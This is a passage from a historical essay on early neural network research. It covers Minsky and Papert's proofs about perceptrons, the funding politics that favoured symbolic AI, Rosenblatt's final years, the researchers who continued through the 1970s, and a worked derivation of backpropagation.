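A figure is connected if it is all in one piece. The proof that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot recognise connected figures needs only four figures and some addition. Each can be drawn as three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short upright links the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. The bars are several times longer than the diameter of any detector, so no detector covers parts of both ends.

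Let S be the weighted sum for the first figure, minus the threshold. Moving the link at the left end affects only the detectors near that end, so it changes S by the same amount a whatever the right end looks like. Moving the link at the right end likewise changes S by b.

| Left link | Right link | In one piece? | Sum minus threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle to top | middle to top | no | S |
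| middle to bottom | middle to top | yes | S + a |
| middle to top | middle to bottom | yes | S + b |
| middle to bottom | middle to bottom | no | S + a + b |

To classify the first three figures correctly, the perceptron needs S to be zero or less and both S + a and S + b to be above zero. Then a must be positive, so S + a + b is also above zero, and the perceptron wrongly accepts the last figure as connected. The algebra is the same as for exclusive-or, since the figure is in one piece exactly when the two ends differ. The proof does not depend on how the perceptron learns, so more training or a better learning rule would not help, and neither would more detectors of the same diameter.

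The proof is harder for detectors whose points can lie anywhere on the grid. It constructs figures whose connectedness depends on whether a number is odd or even. Minsky and Papert calculated that on a 100-by-100 grid with opposite edges joined, some detectors would have to cover many hundreds of points.

The book also shows that, among properties that survive stretching and bending, a perceptron of fixed order can compute only those determined by the number of pieces minus the number of holes, known as the Euler number. On a square grid, this is the number of black cells, minus the number of touching pairs, plus the number of solid two-by-two blocks, all of which small detectors can count. The Euler number is 1 in all four figures above, because the connected ones have one piece and no hole, while the others have two pieces and a hole enclosed by the two linked bars. If the figures never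 had holes, a perceptron with small detectors could count the pieces. It cannot do so in general because a hole can cancel out a piece.

### Why the authors cared about size

Minsky later recalled that by 1965 people were seeking money for bigger machines, although the existing ones did not seem to be making progress. He and Papert wanted to know how much the extra size would help. In their book, they wrote that perceptron projects had done well on very simple problems but that performance deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, and that larger machines and longer running times helped little.

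Order gives a way to predict this. If a task has a fixed order, a designer can use the same kind of detector on an image of any size. If the order grows with the image, a design that works on a small grid will fail on a larger one unless its detectors also get bigger. An ordinary program, however, can test connectedness on a grid of any size. It starts at a black point, marks the black points touching it, then those touching the marked ones, and so on until there are no more. If any black point is still unmarked, the figure has more than one piece. Minsky and Papert were surprised at how little memory a serial computer needed for the task.

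The weights can also become very large. A perceptron can compute parity with one mask for every possible set of points if single-point masks have a weight of 1 and the weight doubles and changes sign with each added point. With 20 points, that means over a million masks, and the largest weight is 524,288 times the smallest. A motor-driven potentiometer could not have held such a range. Minsky and Papert found tasks for which the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows even faster than exponentially.

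Novikoff's limit on the number of corrections during training, R²/γ², also grows exponentially, reaching 10ⁿ for these parity weights on n points. On a grid of ten points, which has only 1,024 possible figures, the theorem guarantees success after at most ten billion corrections. Training might finish much sooner, but the size of the limit supports Minsky and Papert's complaint that citing the convergence theorem as assurance was "vacuous". A machine with a finite number of weight settings would also find a solution eventually by trying them all, so what matters is how much faster it learns than that.

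These results apply only to perceptrons that must classify every possible figure correctly. A machine for reading map symbols or letters does not have to handle spirals and random dots, and the theorems leave open how well a low-order perceptron could do on the images people wanted to sort. Minsky and Papert accepted that a perceptron with detectors designed for a suitable task could learn usefully, and directed their criticism at machines with random detectors that were supposed to learn anything.

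### The page on multilayer networks

Near the end of the book, on pages 231 and 232, Minsky and Papert make some brief observations about machines with several layers. Networks with loops, in which signals can travel back to earlier units, raise all the questions of the general theory of computing machines. Networks without loops, but with a limit on order at each layer, can perform only tasks of finite order. If the absence of loops is the only restriction, a network can compute anything, which they call "the monster of vacuous generality".

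The observation about finite order is correct, but less discouraging than it sounds. If every unit takes k inputs, a unit in the second layer can depend on k² points and one in the tenth layer on k¹⁰. For example, a network can find the parity of 1,024 points by taking the exclusive-or of neighbouring pairs, then of pairs of results, and so on for ten rounds, with no unit needing more than three inputs.

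In the passage that readers remembered, Minsky and Papert praised the simple perceptron for its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity as a form of parallel computation, but saw no reason to suppose that these virtues would carry over to many layers. They considered it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a profound reason why there could be none. The book does not prove that multilayer networks cannot learn, and Minsky and Papert did not claim that it did.

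Some of the pessimism came from Minsky and Papert themselves. Their 1971 report to the laboratory's funders, which MIT reissued in January 1972 as *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, discusses a machine whose detectors are themselves threshold units connected to the whole image, which makes it a network with hidden units. They said that practically nothing was known about what it could compute, but they believed it could do "little more than can a low order perceptron". Parity, the task of telling whether the number of black points is odd, is evidence against that belief. It has the highest possible order, yet the machine can compute it with only one hidden unit for each point. The first unit fires when at least one point is black, the second when at least two are, and so on. If the output unit weights them +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the sum is 1 when the number of black points is odd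 and 0 when it is even. The harder question was whether a machine could learn such weights, and nobody at MIT or in the groups Minsky and Papert criticised had a good method for that.

Minsky never quite gave up the wider claim. In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in 2011, he said that a machine that only passes signals from layer to layer cannot learn to count the objects in a picture. He blamed a "false rumor" for the belief that a different training method had overcome this. He was right about networks with a fixed number of layers and a fixed limit on what each unit covers. But without those limits a layered network can compute any logical function, as Hawkins noted in 1961, so the remaining questions are how large the network must be and how long it takes to learn.

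### The dates

Popular accounts simplify the book's role in history. Lehigh University's online exhibit note *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* says that the critique temporarily made neural networks an unpopular field of study. The university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* distinguish more carefully between the theorems and the false conclusions people drew from them, and say that the field lost more than a decade of progress because of those conclusions.

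But two of the three main American groups, Widrow's and SRI's, had left the field by about 1966, three years before the book came out. Draft chapters circulated before publication, but too late to affect either group. According to its library record, *Linear Separation and Learning* (1968), a reprint of one chapter's page proofs, replaced an MIT memo of March 1968.

It seems more likely that the arguments did the damage before the book appeared. Minsky had published his doubts in 1961 and had been raising them at conferences since the late 1950s. Charles Rosen of SRI later said of Minsky, "I know he knocked the hell out of our perceptron business." In the same round of interviews, Rosen also said that research money was running out and that it was getting harder to do a little more each time. His colleague Nilsson thought they had gone about as far as they could. Widrow attributed his own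 departure to his failure to train layered networks. The critique therefore seems to have hurt the SRI group to some extent and Widrow's hardly at all, but it is hard to be more precise because the interviews took place about two decades after the events.

Only Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons in 1969. He was working on one called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak. He had already lost most of the support he needed for large machines, and he died in a boating accident in July 1971. That left very few people with both a reason and the means to answer Minsky and Papert's book.

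### Block's reply and Widrow's dismissal

The nearest thing to an official reply came from David Block, a mathematician at Cornell and a colleague of Rosenblatt, who reviewed the book in 1970. According to the blog post *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), which quotes the review at length, Block praised Minsky and Papert's "mathematical virtuosity" but called the title "seriously misleading" to a reader who wanted to learn about perceptrons in general, because they had used the name for a restricted class of machines. An enthusiast would have been more interested in perceptrons with several layers, feedback and connections within a layer. Block wrote that the critics had mistaken what Rosenblatt's group saw as a temporary handhold for the final structure.

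Block was right about the group's programme. Kesten (1963), in *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons*, had analysed the scheme in which pictures shown in succession come to switch on the same units. Rosenblatt's group was therefore publishing mathematics on machines with two layers of association units six years before the book appeared. But Block could not cite a result that answered the critics. He conceded that the work on such machines had been difficult and hoped for mathematical tools that did not yet exist. His claim that perceptrons' potential was "still mostly unexplored" was as much an intuitive judgement as the one he was attacking.

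Block also objected to the choice of problems. Nobody can see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. The cover of the book showed two winding patterns, one connected and one not, and it was almost impossible to tell by eye which was which. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so he would have been suspicious of a machine that did better than people. This is a good answer for parity but a weaker one for connectedness, because people do see at once whether a simple picture shows one object or two. Rosenblatt had listed the separation of a figure from its background among the most baffling obstacles to his theory. The answer also did not help anyone who had wanted perceptrons for engineering, such as the Air Force officers who hoped to use them on aerial photographs.

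Widrow, who did see himself as an engineer, thought more bluntly that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything. He said the mathematics was good but "pretty much irrelevant", since his own group had been working with much more sophisticated structures. His criticism of the theorems is fair, since they do not cover a network with two adjustable layers, but it is a less convincing defence of the research because he had given up on those structures before the book came out. In 1990 he and Lehr also argued that the limited power of a single unit is partly a strength, because a network that can compute every function may simply memorise its examples, while a more limited one has a better chance of being right about new ones.

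### What the authors said about their own book

Minsky at first claimed a larger effect for the book than the dates support. He told an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". He said the book was too good, because he and Papert had spent a year too long on it and proved all the easy conjectures. By his account, this left beginners nothing to work on, and ten years passed without another significant paper on the subject.

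According to this explanation, the book exhausted a topic, whereas in the popular story it discredited a field. This explanation may well be true of the mathematics of single-layer perceptrons, but it is much less likely to be true of neural networks as a whole. A few researchers continued to work on neural networks throughout the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan.

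Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, gave a more guarded account after neural networks had come back into fashion. He told the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsman sent to kill Snow White, the neural network approach, and brought back a pig's heart as proof that she was dead. He admitted that there was some hostility behind the research, and that it was partly meant to stop money and effort from going into misleading applications. But he insisted that they had seen the work as a way of understanding perceptrons, and that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do. He thought that researchers who wanted one mechanism to explain all intelligence were almost bound to read a list of limits as a rejection of the whole approach.

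The book partly supports him. Its results on convexity and the Euler number are positive, and the introduction denies any opposition to machines that learn. But the introduction also dismisses most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". It describes Minsky and Papert's motive as a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception about machines that store what they learn across the whole network. These remarks, the passage on multilayer networks and the report to funders make it hard to blame the sweeping interpretation on careless readers alone. Papert himself conceded that the book misleadingly suggested that single-layer networks were the heart of the approach.

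### Was the verdict settled socially?

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran made the fullest case that the theorems did not settle the matter, in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He uses a distinction from the sociologist Trevor Pinch, which Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020) explains. Researchers working on a problem treat a disputed result as open and argue about what follows from it, while outsiders and later generations treat it as closed and repeat an official history of what it showed. In the official history of the perceptrons controversy, Minsky and Papert proved that progress in neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran argues that this version took hold because symbolic AI, which is based on explicit symbols and rules, had become the established form of the field, with its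 own funding and lines of authority.

Several things support him. The theorems on fixed detectors do not imply that all neural networks are useless, and Block pointed this out in print within a year. The people best placed to make this argument had moved on or had little money. Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later recalled indifference and political hostility from Minsky and Papert towards his work on neural networks. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of competing hypotheses among the main evidence for their approach. That absence was partly a result of the earlier dispute, so it was weak evidence about which side had been right. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, researchers began to read the same book differently, although its theorems had not changed.

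Olazaran's account is less persuasive if it means that people had no good reason to side with the critics at the time. The judgement that multilayer networks were sterile turned out to be wrong, but in 1969 it fitted everything the main American groups had reported. Even Rosen, who resented Minsky's attacks, called his group's failure to train more than one layer "most critical".

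## How did funding and the rise of symbolic AI affect neural network research?

The US military funded both Rosenblatt and the founders of symbolic AI, but through different agencies. Rosenblatt's main supporter was the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which gave modest grants to individual scientists. The symbolic AI laboratories relied on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Department of Defense set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI projects at ONR, some of them jointly with ARPA, later recalled that ONR worked with sums of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions.

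These figures are recollections, and they are hard to reconcile with that of Richard O'Brien, who headed the biology division at Cornell. He said that Rosenblatt had at one time received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants. O'Brien may have been adding up several agencies, or he may have overstated the amount because he was speaking at Rosenblatt's memorial. Both men agreed that the money later fell far short of what Rosenblatt needed.

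### Who ARPA backed

ARPA concentrated its AI money on a few laboratories. The sociologist James Fleck estimated that it supplied about three quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, and its support had begun a few years earlier. The main centres were at MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. Their founders, Minsky, John McCarthy, Newell and Simon, were all among the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, as Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* notes. Adequate computers were so expensive that ARPA's policy effectively shut out other groups. The SRI group, for example, had no computer for simulations until 1964, when its neural network project was nearly over.

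ARPA had understandable reasons to prefer symbolic AI. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had written programs that proved theorems in logic and played chess, and McCarthy had created LISP, a programming language for handling lists of symbols, which made such programs much easier to write. These programs ran on ordinary digital computers, which became faster and cheaper every year regardless of progress in AI. The Mark I, the Madaline and Minos were special machines with analogue weights, while most computer buyers had chosen digital machines by about 1965. Rosenblatt himself wrote in 1962 that the rival approach had advanced rapidly with the arrival of modern computers, while his own still lacked some of the mathematics it needed.

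Symbolic researchers also argued that learning could wait. Minsky wrote in 1968 that their programs solved much harder problems than self-organising systems did because the programs started with suitable methods and facts. He said that he and his colleagues had agreed to set learning aside until they better understood how to represent knowledge. This was a reasonable choice when nobody could train a hidden layer, but it made learning, the one thing neural networks were good at, look like a distraction. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had already left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, their influential 1963 collection, because they considered progress in that approach "barely discernible".

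Rosenblatt's extravagant predictions probably mattered less than people often suppose, because his rivals made them too. According to the online magazine Technology's Stories, the pioneers of AI were all "consummate promise makers", and Newell and Simon were making bold predictions at about the time the field began to depend on ARPA. Rosenblatt's predictions may well have cost him the respect of other scientists, but similar ones did not keep his rivals from getting money.

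ARPA had been funding symbolic AI laboratories since the early 1960s, before *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, and there is no sign that it ever gave neural networks comparable sums. The dates therefore don't support the claim, sometimes made in accounts from the 1980s revival, that funding moved from neural networks to symbolic AI after the book. Minsky and Papert did hope to divert money from perceptrons, but not much of it remained by 1969.

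### Rosenblatt's last decade

In 1959 Rosenblatt moved from Buffalo to Cornell's main campus in Ithaca, where he ran the Cognitive Systems Research Program, funded mainly by ONR. Marshall Yovits, who managed his early funding at ONR, said that Rosenblatt never got a security clearance because he had belonged to some kind of peace movement during the Korean War. The lack of a clearance probably doesn't explain his later shortage of money, since ONR supported him for more than a decade without one. He was also on good enough terms with the government in 1961 to send the CIA a report on Soviet neural network research, which Dobson and Mosteirin found among his papers.

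Rosenblatt's most ambitious machine was the Tobermory, named after a talking cat in a story by Saki. O'Brien recalled that Rosenblatt wanted it to see a mouse run across the room, hear it squeak and announce aloud that it must be a mouse. In 1963, when the Tobermory was not yet working, Rosenblatt told a reporter that within five years it would be possible to build a machine that did everything an office secretary and receptionist could do.

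Rosenblatt finished only the part that processed speech. The Cognitive Systems Research Program's *Final Summary Report on Contract Nonr 401-40*, which he submitted in March 1971, describes Tobermory, a large perceptron for speech with magnetic-core weights that SRI had helped to develop. In its final form, Tobermory could learn to distinguish any chosen pair of syllables spoken by a variety of people. It also did reasonably well with speakers it had not heard before, which was an achievement for the time, but it was still far from being able to hold a conversation.

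The report also shows how widely Rosenblatt's interests had spread. Over about eleven years the programme produced 12 doctoral theses and two master's theses. Besides simulating perceptrons, its members studied memory in cats, looked for ways to detect a weak laser signal against bright background light, and tested whether extracts from the brains of trained rats affected the behaviour of other rats. Rosenblatt thought the programme's most important theoretical contribution was probably a theory of networks that remember sequences of patterns. He reported new theorems on the convergence of training procedures, but no efficient way to train hidden layers, the fourth problem on his 1962 list.

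Rosenblatt also spent more time on politics. In 1968 he left his research and teaching for three months to campaign for Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was running for president as an opponent of the Vietnam War. In 1970 he went to Washington with a group from Cornell to lobby for the withdrawal of American troops, and he contributed to the group's study of the air war.

The Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed in late 1969, made Rosenblatt's funding harder to justify. It barred the Department of Defense from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". The perceptron had once had such a function, reading aerial photographs, but Rosenblatt now presented his networks as models of the brain. His Office of Naval Research contract ended in 1971. O'Brien called him a victim of the amendment and said that within a few years his money had "melted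 like summer snow".

The amendment may well explain why the contract ended, but not why Rosenblatt had failed to get more money earlier. Growth in federal spending on science had slowed from about 1965, and Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt was failing to attract larger sums well before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. The amendment also doesn't explain why neural networks suffered so much more than symbolic AI. It covered all research under the defence budget, including ARPA's, yet according to Communications of the ACM the AI community as a whole grew steadily during the 1970s.

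The perceptron lost its only prominent advocate when Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident on 11 July 1971, his forty-third birthday. He was crossing Chesapeake Bay with two young friends when the wind shifted and swept him overboard. They pulled him back into the boat but could not revive him.

### From Minos to Shakey

The SRI group adapted far more successfully. When support for Minos ran out in the mid-1960s, the group still could not train its second layer. Rosen met with 15 to 25 people once or twice a week for three or four months and asked them which project would take them from neural networks into the main fields of AI. They chose a mobile robot.

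The SRI group already had a reason to think symbolic methods might suit a robot. In 1963, Larry Roberts of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had described a program that reduced a photograph of simple blocks to a line drawing and compared the lines with stored descriptions of solid shapes. Minos could only assign a picture to one of a few categories. A program with a model of the scene could work out which blocks were there, which is much more useful to a robot moving around them. Roberts's work impressed Richard Duda and Peter Hart, the two members of the group most interested in pattern recognition.

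Nobody in the group knew LISP, so they hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky, to teach them. Nilsson recalled that learning it "started to be more interesting than neural networks". Rosen and his colleagues then spent a year and a half to two years persuading ARPA to pay for the robot. Rosen said this was very difficult, partly because some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background. The official who eventually supported them apparently hoped for a mechanical spy, which Rosen considered a foolish reason.

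The robot, Shakey, moved around rooms containing large blocks. It had a television camera and an internal model of itself and its surroundings. Given a task such as taking a block from one room to another, its programs planned a sequence of actions, used the camera to check whether each had succeeded, and updated the model if something had changed. All the interesting parts depended on explicit symbols and plans. Hart, who joined in 1966, said that by then the neural approach had "intellectually run out of esteem".

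Shakey's publicity was as wild as the perceptron's had been. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the SRI researchers heavily criticised the article, although Rosen admitted it had brought them a lot of attention.

The order of events suggests that ARPA's influence on the group's move away from neural networks was indirect. The group looked for a new subject only after its results had stalled and its money had run out. ARPA's preferences mattered at that point, because a proposal for a larger Minos would have had little chance. Minsky may also have had some influence, since Duda remembered him consulting for the group on a couple of occasions.

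### Would more money have helped?

Rosenblatt's funders doubted that more money would have made much difference. Yovits said, "A large machine in my opinion would have been pointless." He thought Rosenblatt had shown that the perceptron worked in a simple way, and that the electronics of the time could not take it much further. Denicoff thought that any new field makes 80 or 90 per cent of its progress in the first few years, and that every advance after that is slow and difficult. He had often heard scientists say that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough. Minsky was harsher, saying that there had been a great wave of projects, "but nothing happened".

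None of these witnesses is neutral. Yovits and Denicoff were explaining their own agency's decisions, Minsky had argued against perceptrons for years, and O'Brien was mourning a colleague. They were also not quite discussing the same thing, so O'Brien's statement that Rosenblatt had lost his grants is compatible with Yovits's view that a bigger machine would have achieved little.

The evidence better supports the sceptics who doubt that bigger machines would have helped. Minos had thousands of adjustable weights, and its builders still could not train a second layer. The Tobermory was also a large machine, and it brought a solution no closer. Computing time was not the obvious obstacle either, since Rosenblatt's programme ran simulations at Cornell and at a New York computing centre supported by the Atomic Energy Commission. The field lacked a piece of mathematics that Werbos worked out as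 a doctoral student in the early 1970s, without a special machine or a large grant.

With more money for people, a few well-supported laboratories would have trained students who cared about hidden layers, and some of those students might have found backpropagation earlier, or at least noticed when Werbos found it. Symbolic AI had laboratories like this, so when SRI needed someone who knew LISP, MIT could send a graduate. ONR's smaller sums were enough to support a similar group of 12 doctoral students under Rosenblatt, but they worked on so many subjects that few can have spent long on training networks with several layers.

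Archives could settle some of the remaining disagreement. ONR's contract files should show how much Rosenblatt received each year, and so whether Denicoff's or O'Brien's figure is more accurate. Any proposals he sent to ARPA, and the reviewers' comments on them, would be even more useful. If he asked mainly for hardware, Yovits was probably right that the money would have bought larger machines with the same problem. If he asked for mathematicians to work on hidden layers and ARPA refused, the case that funding held the field back would be much stronger. His students' 12 theses would also show how many of them tried to solve the problem and where they got stuck.

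### The researchers who carried on

Neural network research continued throughout the 1970s, mostly outside AI. In the United States, scattered individuals kept the work going. It was stronger in Europe, where it was closely linked to psychology and brain research. In a 1973 review of AI for the British government's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill treated computer-based research on the nervous system as one of the field's three main areas.

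James Anderson, who spent most of his career at Brown University, and Teuvo Kohonen, at the Helsinki University of Technology, studied associative memory, in which one pattern calls up another. Each published a simple version in 1972. Suppose a network must learn to answer the input pattern a with the output pattern p, and the input b with the output q. Let a and b be lists of numbers of length 1. The weight from input j to output i is

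wᵢⱼ = pᵢaⱼ + qᵢbⱼ

so each pair simply adds its own contribution to every weight, much as Hebb had proposed in 1949. If the network then receives a, its output is

p + (a·b)q

where a·b measures how much the two inputs overlap. With no overlap the answer is exactly p. With an overlap of 0.2 the answer is p plus a fifth of q, so similar memories interfere with one another. Every weight helps to store every pair, which means that losing a few weights blurs all the memories a little and erases none of them. The network has no hidden units, and the training data give the right value for each output, so the credit assignment problem never arises.

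Other researchers avoided the problem by building networks that learned without being given the correct answers. Stephen Grossberg developed networks that sort patterns into categories, and he studied how they could learn new patterns without destroying old ones. In Germany, Christoph von der Malsburg showed in 1973 how cells like those of the visual system could organise themselves through experience. He and David Willshaw later explained how two sheets of cells could become connected so that neighbours in one sheet link to neighbours in the other. Kohonen built on this idea in the early 1980s.

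At the laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, Kunihiko Fukushima developed layered networks, inspired by the visual system, that learned to pick out features without being told the right answers. Shun-ichi Amari, at the University of Tokyo, worked on the mathematics of associative memory and self-organisation. A university post or a broadcaster's laboratory was enough for this research because it needed only theory and modest computer simulations, not large motor-driven machines.

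David Marr published influential neural theories of parts of the brain between 1969 and 1971. He could have continued this work, but he moved into computer vision within symbolic AI. He moved because his views had changed, not because he lacked money. He had come to think that describing neurons was not enough, and that researchers first had to understand what task the brain was performing.

The researchers who remained often did not know one another's work. David Rumelhart, who came to neural networks from symbolic cognitive science, recalled that they worked "pretty much in isolation" and were hardly visible to people in AI, psychology or engineering. In 1979 Anderson and Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for vision as a student in Britain, organised a small meeting in La Jolla, California, to bring some of them together.

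## What was the missing training method, and could it have been run earlier?

The missing method was backpropagation, which needs no mathematics more advanced than the chain rule, written down by Leibniz in 1676. For each weight, it computes how fast the output error would change if that weight changed slightly, which is all the information gradient descent requires. Several people had found the method earlier, but the version that spread came from Rumelhart and Williams at the University of California, San Diego, and Hinton at Carnegie Mellon. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, called it the generalised delta rule because it extends Widrow and Hoff's LMS rule to hidden units. The report became a book chapter in 1986.

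### From the output error back to the hidden weights

The first step is to replace the threshold with a sigmoid:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here s is the unit's weighted sum and e is the constant 2.718… . A sum of 0 gives an output of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The slope of the curve is σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), so a program that already has the unit's output can compute the slope with one subtraction and one multiplication. The slope is largest, at ¼, when the output is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as the output approaches 0 or 1.

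Take a network with one hidden layer and one output unit. The forward pass computes the output:

uⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ and hⱼ = σ(uⱼ)

s = Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ and o = σ(s)

The sign Σ means the sum over all the terms. Input i is xᵢ, and wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j. Hidden unit j has the weighted sum uⱼ and the output hⱼ, which goes to the output unit through the weight vⱼ. The output unit has the weighted sum s and the output o. Each unit's threshold again counts as one more weight, on a constant input of 1. If the target is t, the error on this example is E = ½(t − o)², where the ½ only serves to cancel a 2 later.

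The backward pass starts at the output unit. A small rise in s raises o at the rate o(1 − o), and a small rise in o lowers E at the rate t − o. The chain rule says to multiply the two rates:

δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o)

The result δ is the output unit's error signal, the rate at which E falls as the sum s rises. If δ is positive, s should increase.

A hidden unit has no target, but the same reasoning reaches it through the output unit. A small rise in uⱼ raises hⱼ at the rate hⱼ(1 − hⱼ), a rise in hⱼ raises s at the rate vⱼ, and a rise in s lowers E at the rate δ. The hidden unit's error signal is therefore

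δⱼ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) × vⱼδ

If the hidden unit feeds several later units, each of them contributes its own error signal times the connecting weight, and the contributions add up:

δⱼ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

where k runs over the later units. This formula solves the credit assignment problem. A hidden unit gets more of the blame if it has a strong connection to a unit that was badly wrong, and less if its own output is already so close to 0 or 1 that changing its sum would hardly matter. In a deeper network the same formula gives the error signals of the layer before, and so on back to the inputs.

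Every weight then changes by

Δw = η × (error signal of the unit it leads into) × (value it carries)

which is η δ hⱼ for an output weight and η δⱼ xᵢ for a hidden one, with η setting the size of the step. This is the LMS rule again, except that the error signal has replaced the plain difference between target and sum. The whole backward pass has to finish before any weight changes, because the hidden errors depend on the old output weights.

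### One step by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine adjustable numbers. Suppose they start like this:

| Unit | Threshold weight | First incoming weight | Second incoming weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Output unit | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The input is (1, 0), the target is 1, as exclusive-or requires, and η is 0.5. The forward pass gives:

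- hidden unit 1: u₁ = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so h₁ = 0.622
- hidden unit 2: u₂ = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so h₂ = 0.450
- output unit: s = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.622 − 0.4 × 0.450 = 0.293, so o = 0.573

The output is too low by 0.427, and the error is ½ × 0.427² = 0.0912. The backward pass gives:

- output unit: δ = 0.427 × 0.573 × 0.427 = 0.1045
- hidden unit 1: δ₁ = 0.622 × 0.378 × 0.6 × 0.1045 = 0.0147
- hidden unit 2: δ₂ = 0.450 × 0.550 × (−0.4) × 0.1045 = −0.0103

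The signs make sense. Hidden unit 1 pushes the output up, so its sum should rise, while hidden unit 2 pushes the output down, so its sum should fall. The new weights are:

| Unit | Threshold weight | First incoming weight | Second incoming weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 0.2074 | 0.3074 | −0.5 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 0.0948 | −0.3052 | 0.4 |
| Output unit | 0.1523 | 0.6325 | −0.3765 |

The weights on the second input don't change because that input was 0. Running the network again on (1, 0) gives an output of 0.594, and the error has fallen to 0.0825.

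We can check the calculus by changing one weight and measuring the error. If we return to the old weights and raise only the one from the first input to hidden unit 1, from 0.30 to 0.31, the error falls from 0.091237 to 0.091090. That is a drop of 0.0147 per unit of weight, which matches δ₁ × x₁.

The step also increased the error on the input (0, 0), where the output should be 0 but rose from 0.555 to 0.575. The other three examples will pull the weights in other directions, and training has to reconcile these conflicting changes through many small corrections. This is the main reason backpropagation needs so many repetitions even on tiny problems.

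### What the backward pass saves

The brute-force check can also train a network. It nudges one weight at a time, runs the network forward, records how much the error changed, and restores the weight. After testing every weight, it adjusts them all to reduce the error. This takes no calculus, but a network with N weights needs N extra forward passes for each example. The nine weights above need nine extra passes, and the 18,629 weights in NETtalk, a 1986 network that learned to pronounce English text, would need 18,629.

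Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one backward pass, which Rumelhart and colleagues point out has the same computational complexity as the forward pass. It saves work by reusing intermediate results. In the worked example, the program computes δ once and uses it for both hidden units, and computes δ₁ once and uses it for all the weights leading into hidden unit 1. Nudging the weights one at a time repeats that shared work for every weight.

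Minsky had apparently run into this problem himself. Werbos wrote that Minsky once experimented with a "jitters" machine that estimated one derivative per cycle by making brute-force changes to selected variables. With many variables, such a machine spends nearly all its time working out which way to change them.

### Starting weights and local minima

The initial weights must differ from one hidden unit to the next. Rosenblatt had shown that hidden units with identical weights get identical corrections and so stay identical, and he solved this by making the corrections random. Rumelhart and colleagues instead randomized the starting weights and kept the learning rule deterministic. They described the state in which all weights are equal as a kind of local maximum of the error, so a network that starts slightly away from it moves further away and does not return.

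Local minima are a more serious worry, and Minsky later gave them as one of his reasons for thinking the method impractical. With hidden units, the error surface is no longer the smooth bowl of the LMS rule, so gradient descent can in principle stop at a point where the error is well above the lowest possible. The derivation doesn't rule this out, and backpropagation has no equivalent of the perceptron convergence theorem.

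Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams answered with experiments. They trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and training got stuck only twice, both times in a network with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. The stuck network gave the correct output for (0, 0) and (1, 0) but 0.5 for the other two inputs, and more training only made its weights larger.

Even those two cases may not have been true local minima. According to a footnote in the 1985 report, the network escaped when η was 0.5 or more. Many of the hundreds of other runs used one hidden unit and direct connections. *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global Minima* (1996) proves that training this design reaches the correct solution in the limit with probability one. The only other level points on its error surface are saddle points, from which the error falls in at least one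 direction. Hamey's *XOR has no local minima* (1998) proved that the exclusive-or problem, long thought to have local minima, has none. The surface does have very flat regions where hidden units are stuck near 0 or 1, and these can look like minima in a program with limited numerical precision.

That is reassuring only for very small networks. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, found that the number of local minima grows rapidly as nodes are added. But counting minima doesn't show how bad they are or how often training ends in one. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the *Nature* article that made the method famous, reported poor local minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They suggested that a few extra connections add dimensions to the weight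 space, which provide paths around the barriers. This was an observation from toy problems and not a theorem, but it contradicted the usual intuition that a bigger network must be harder to train.

### The toy problems of 1985 and 1986

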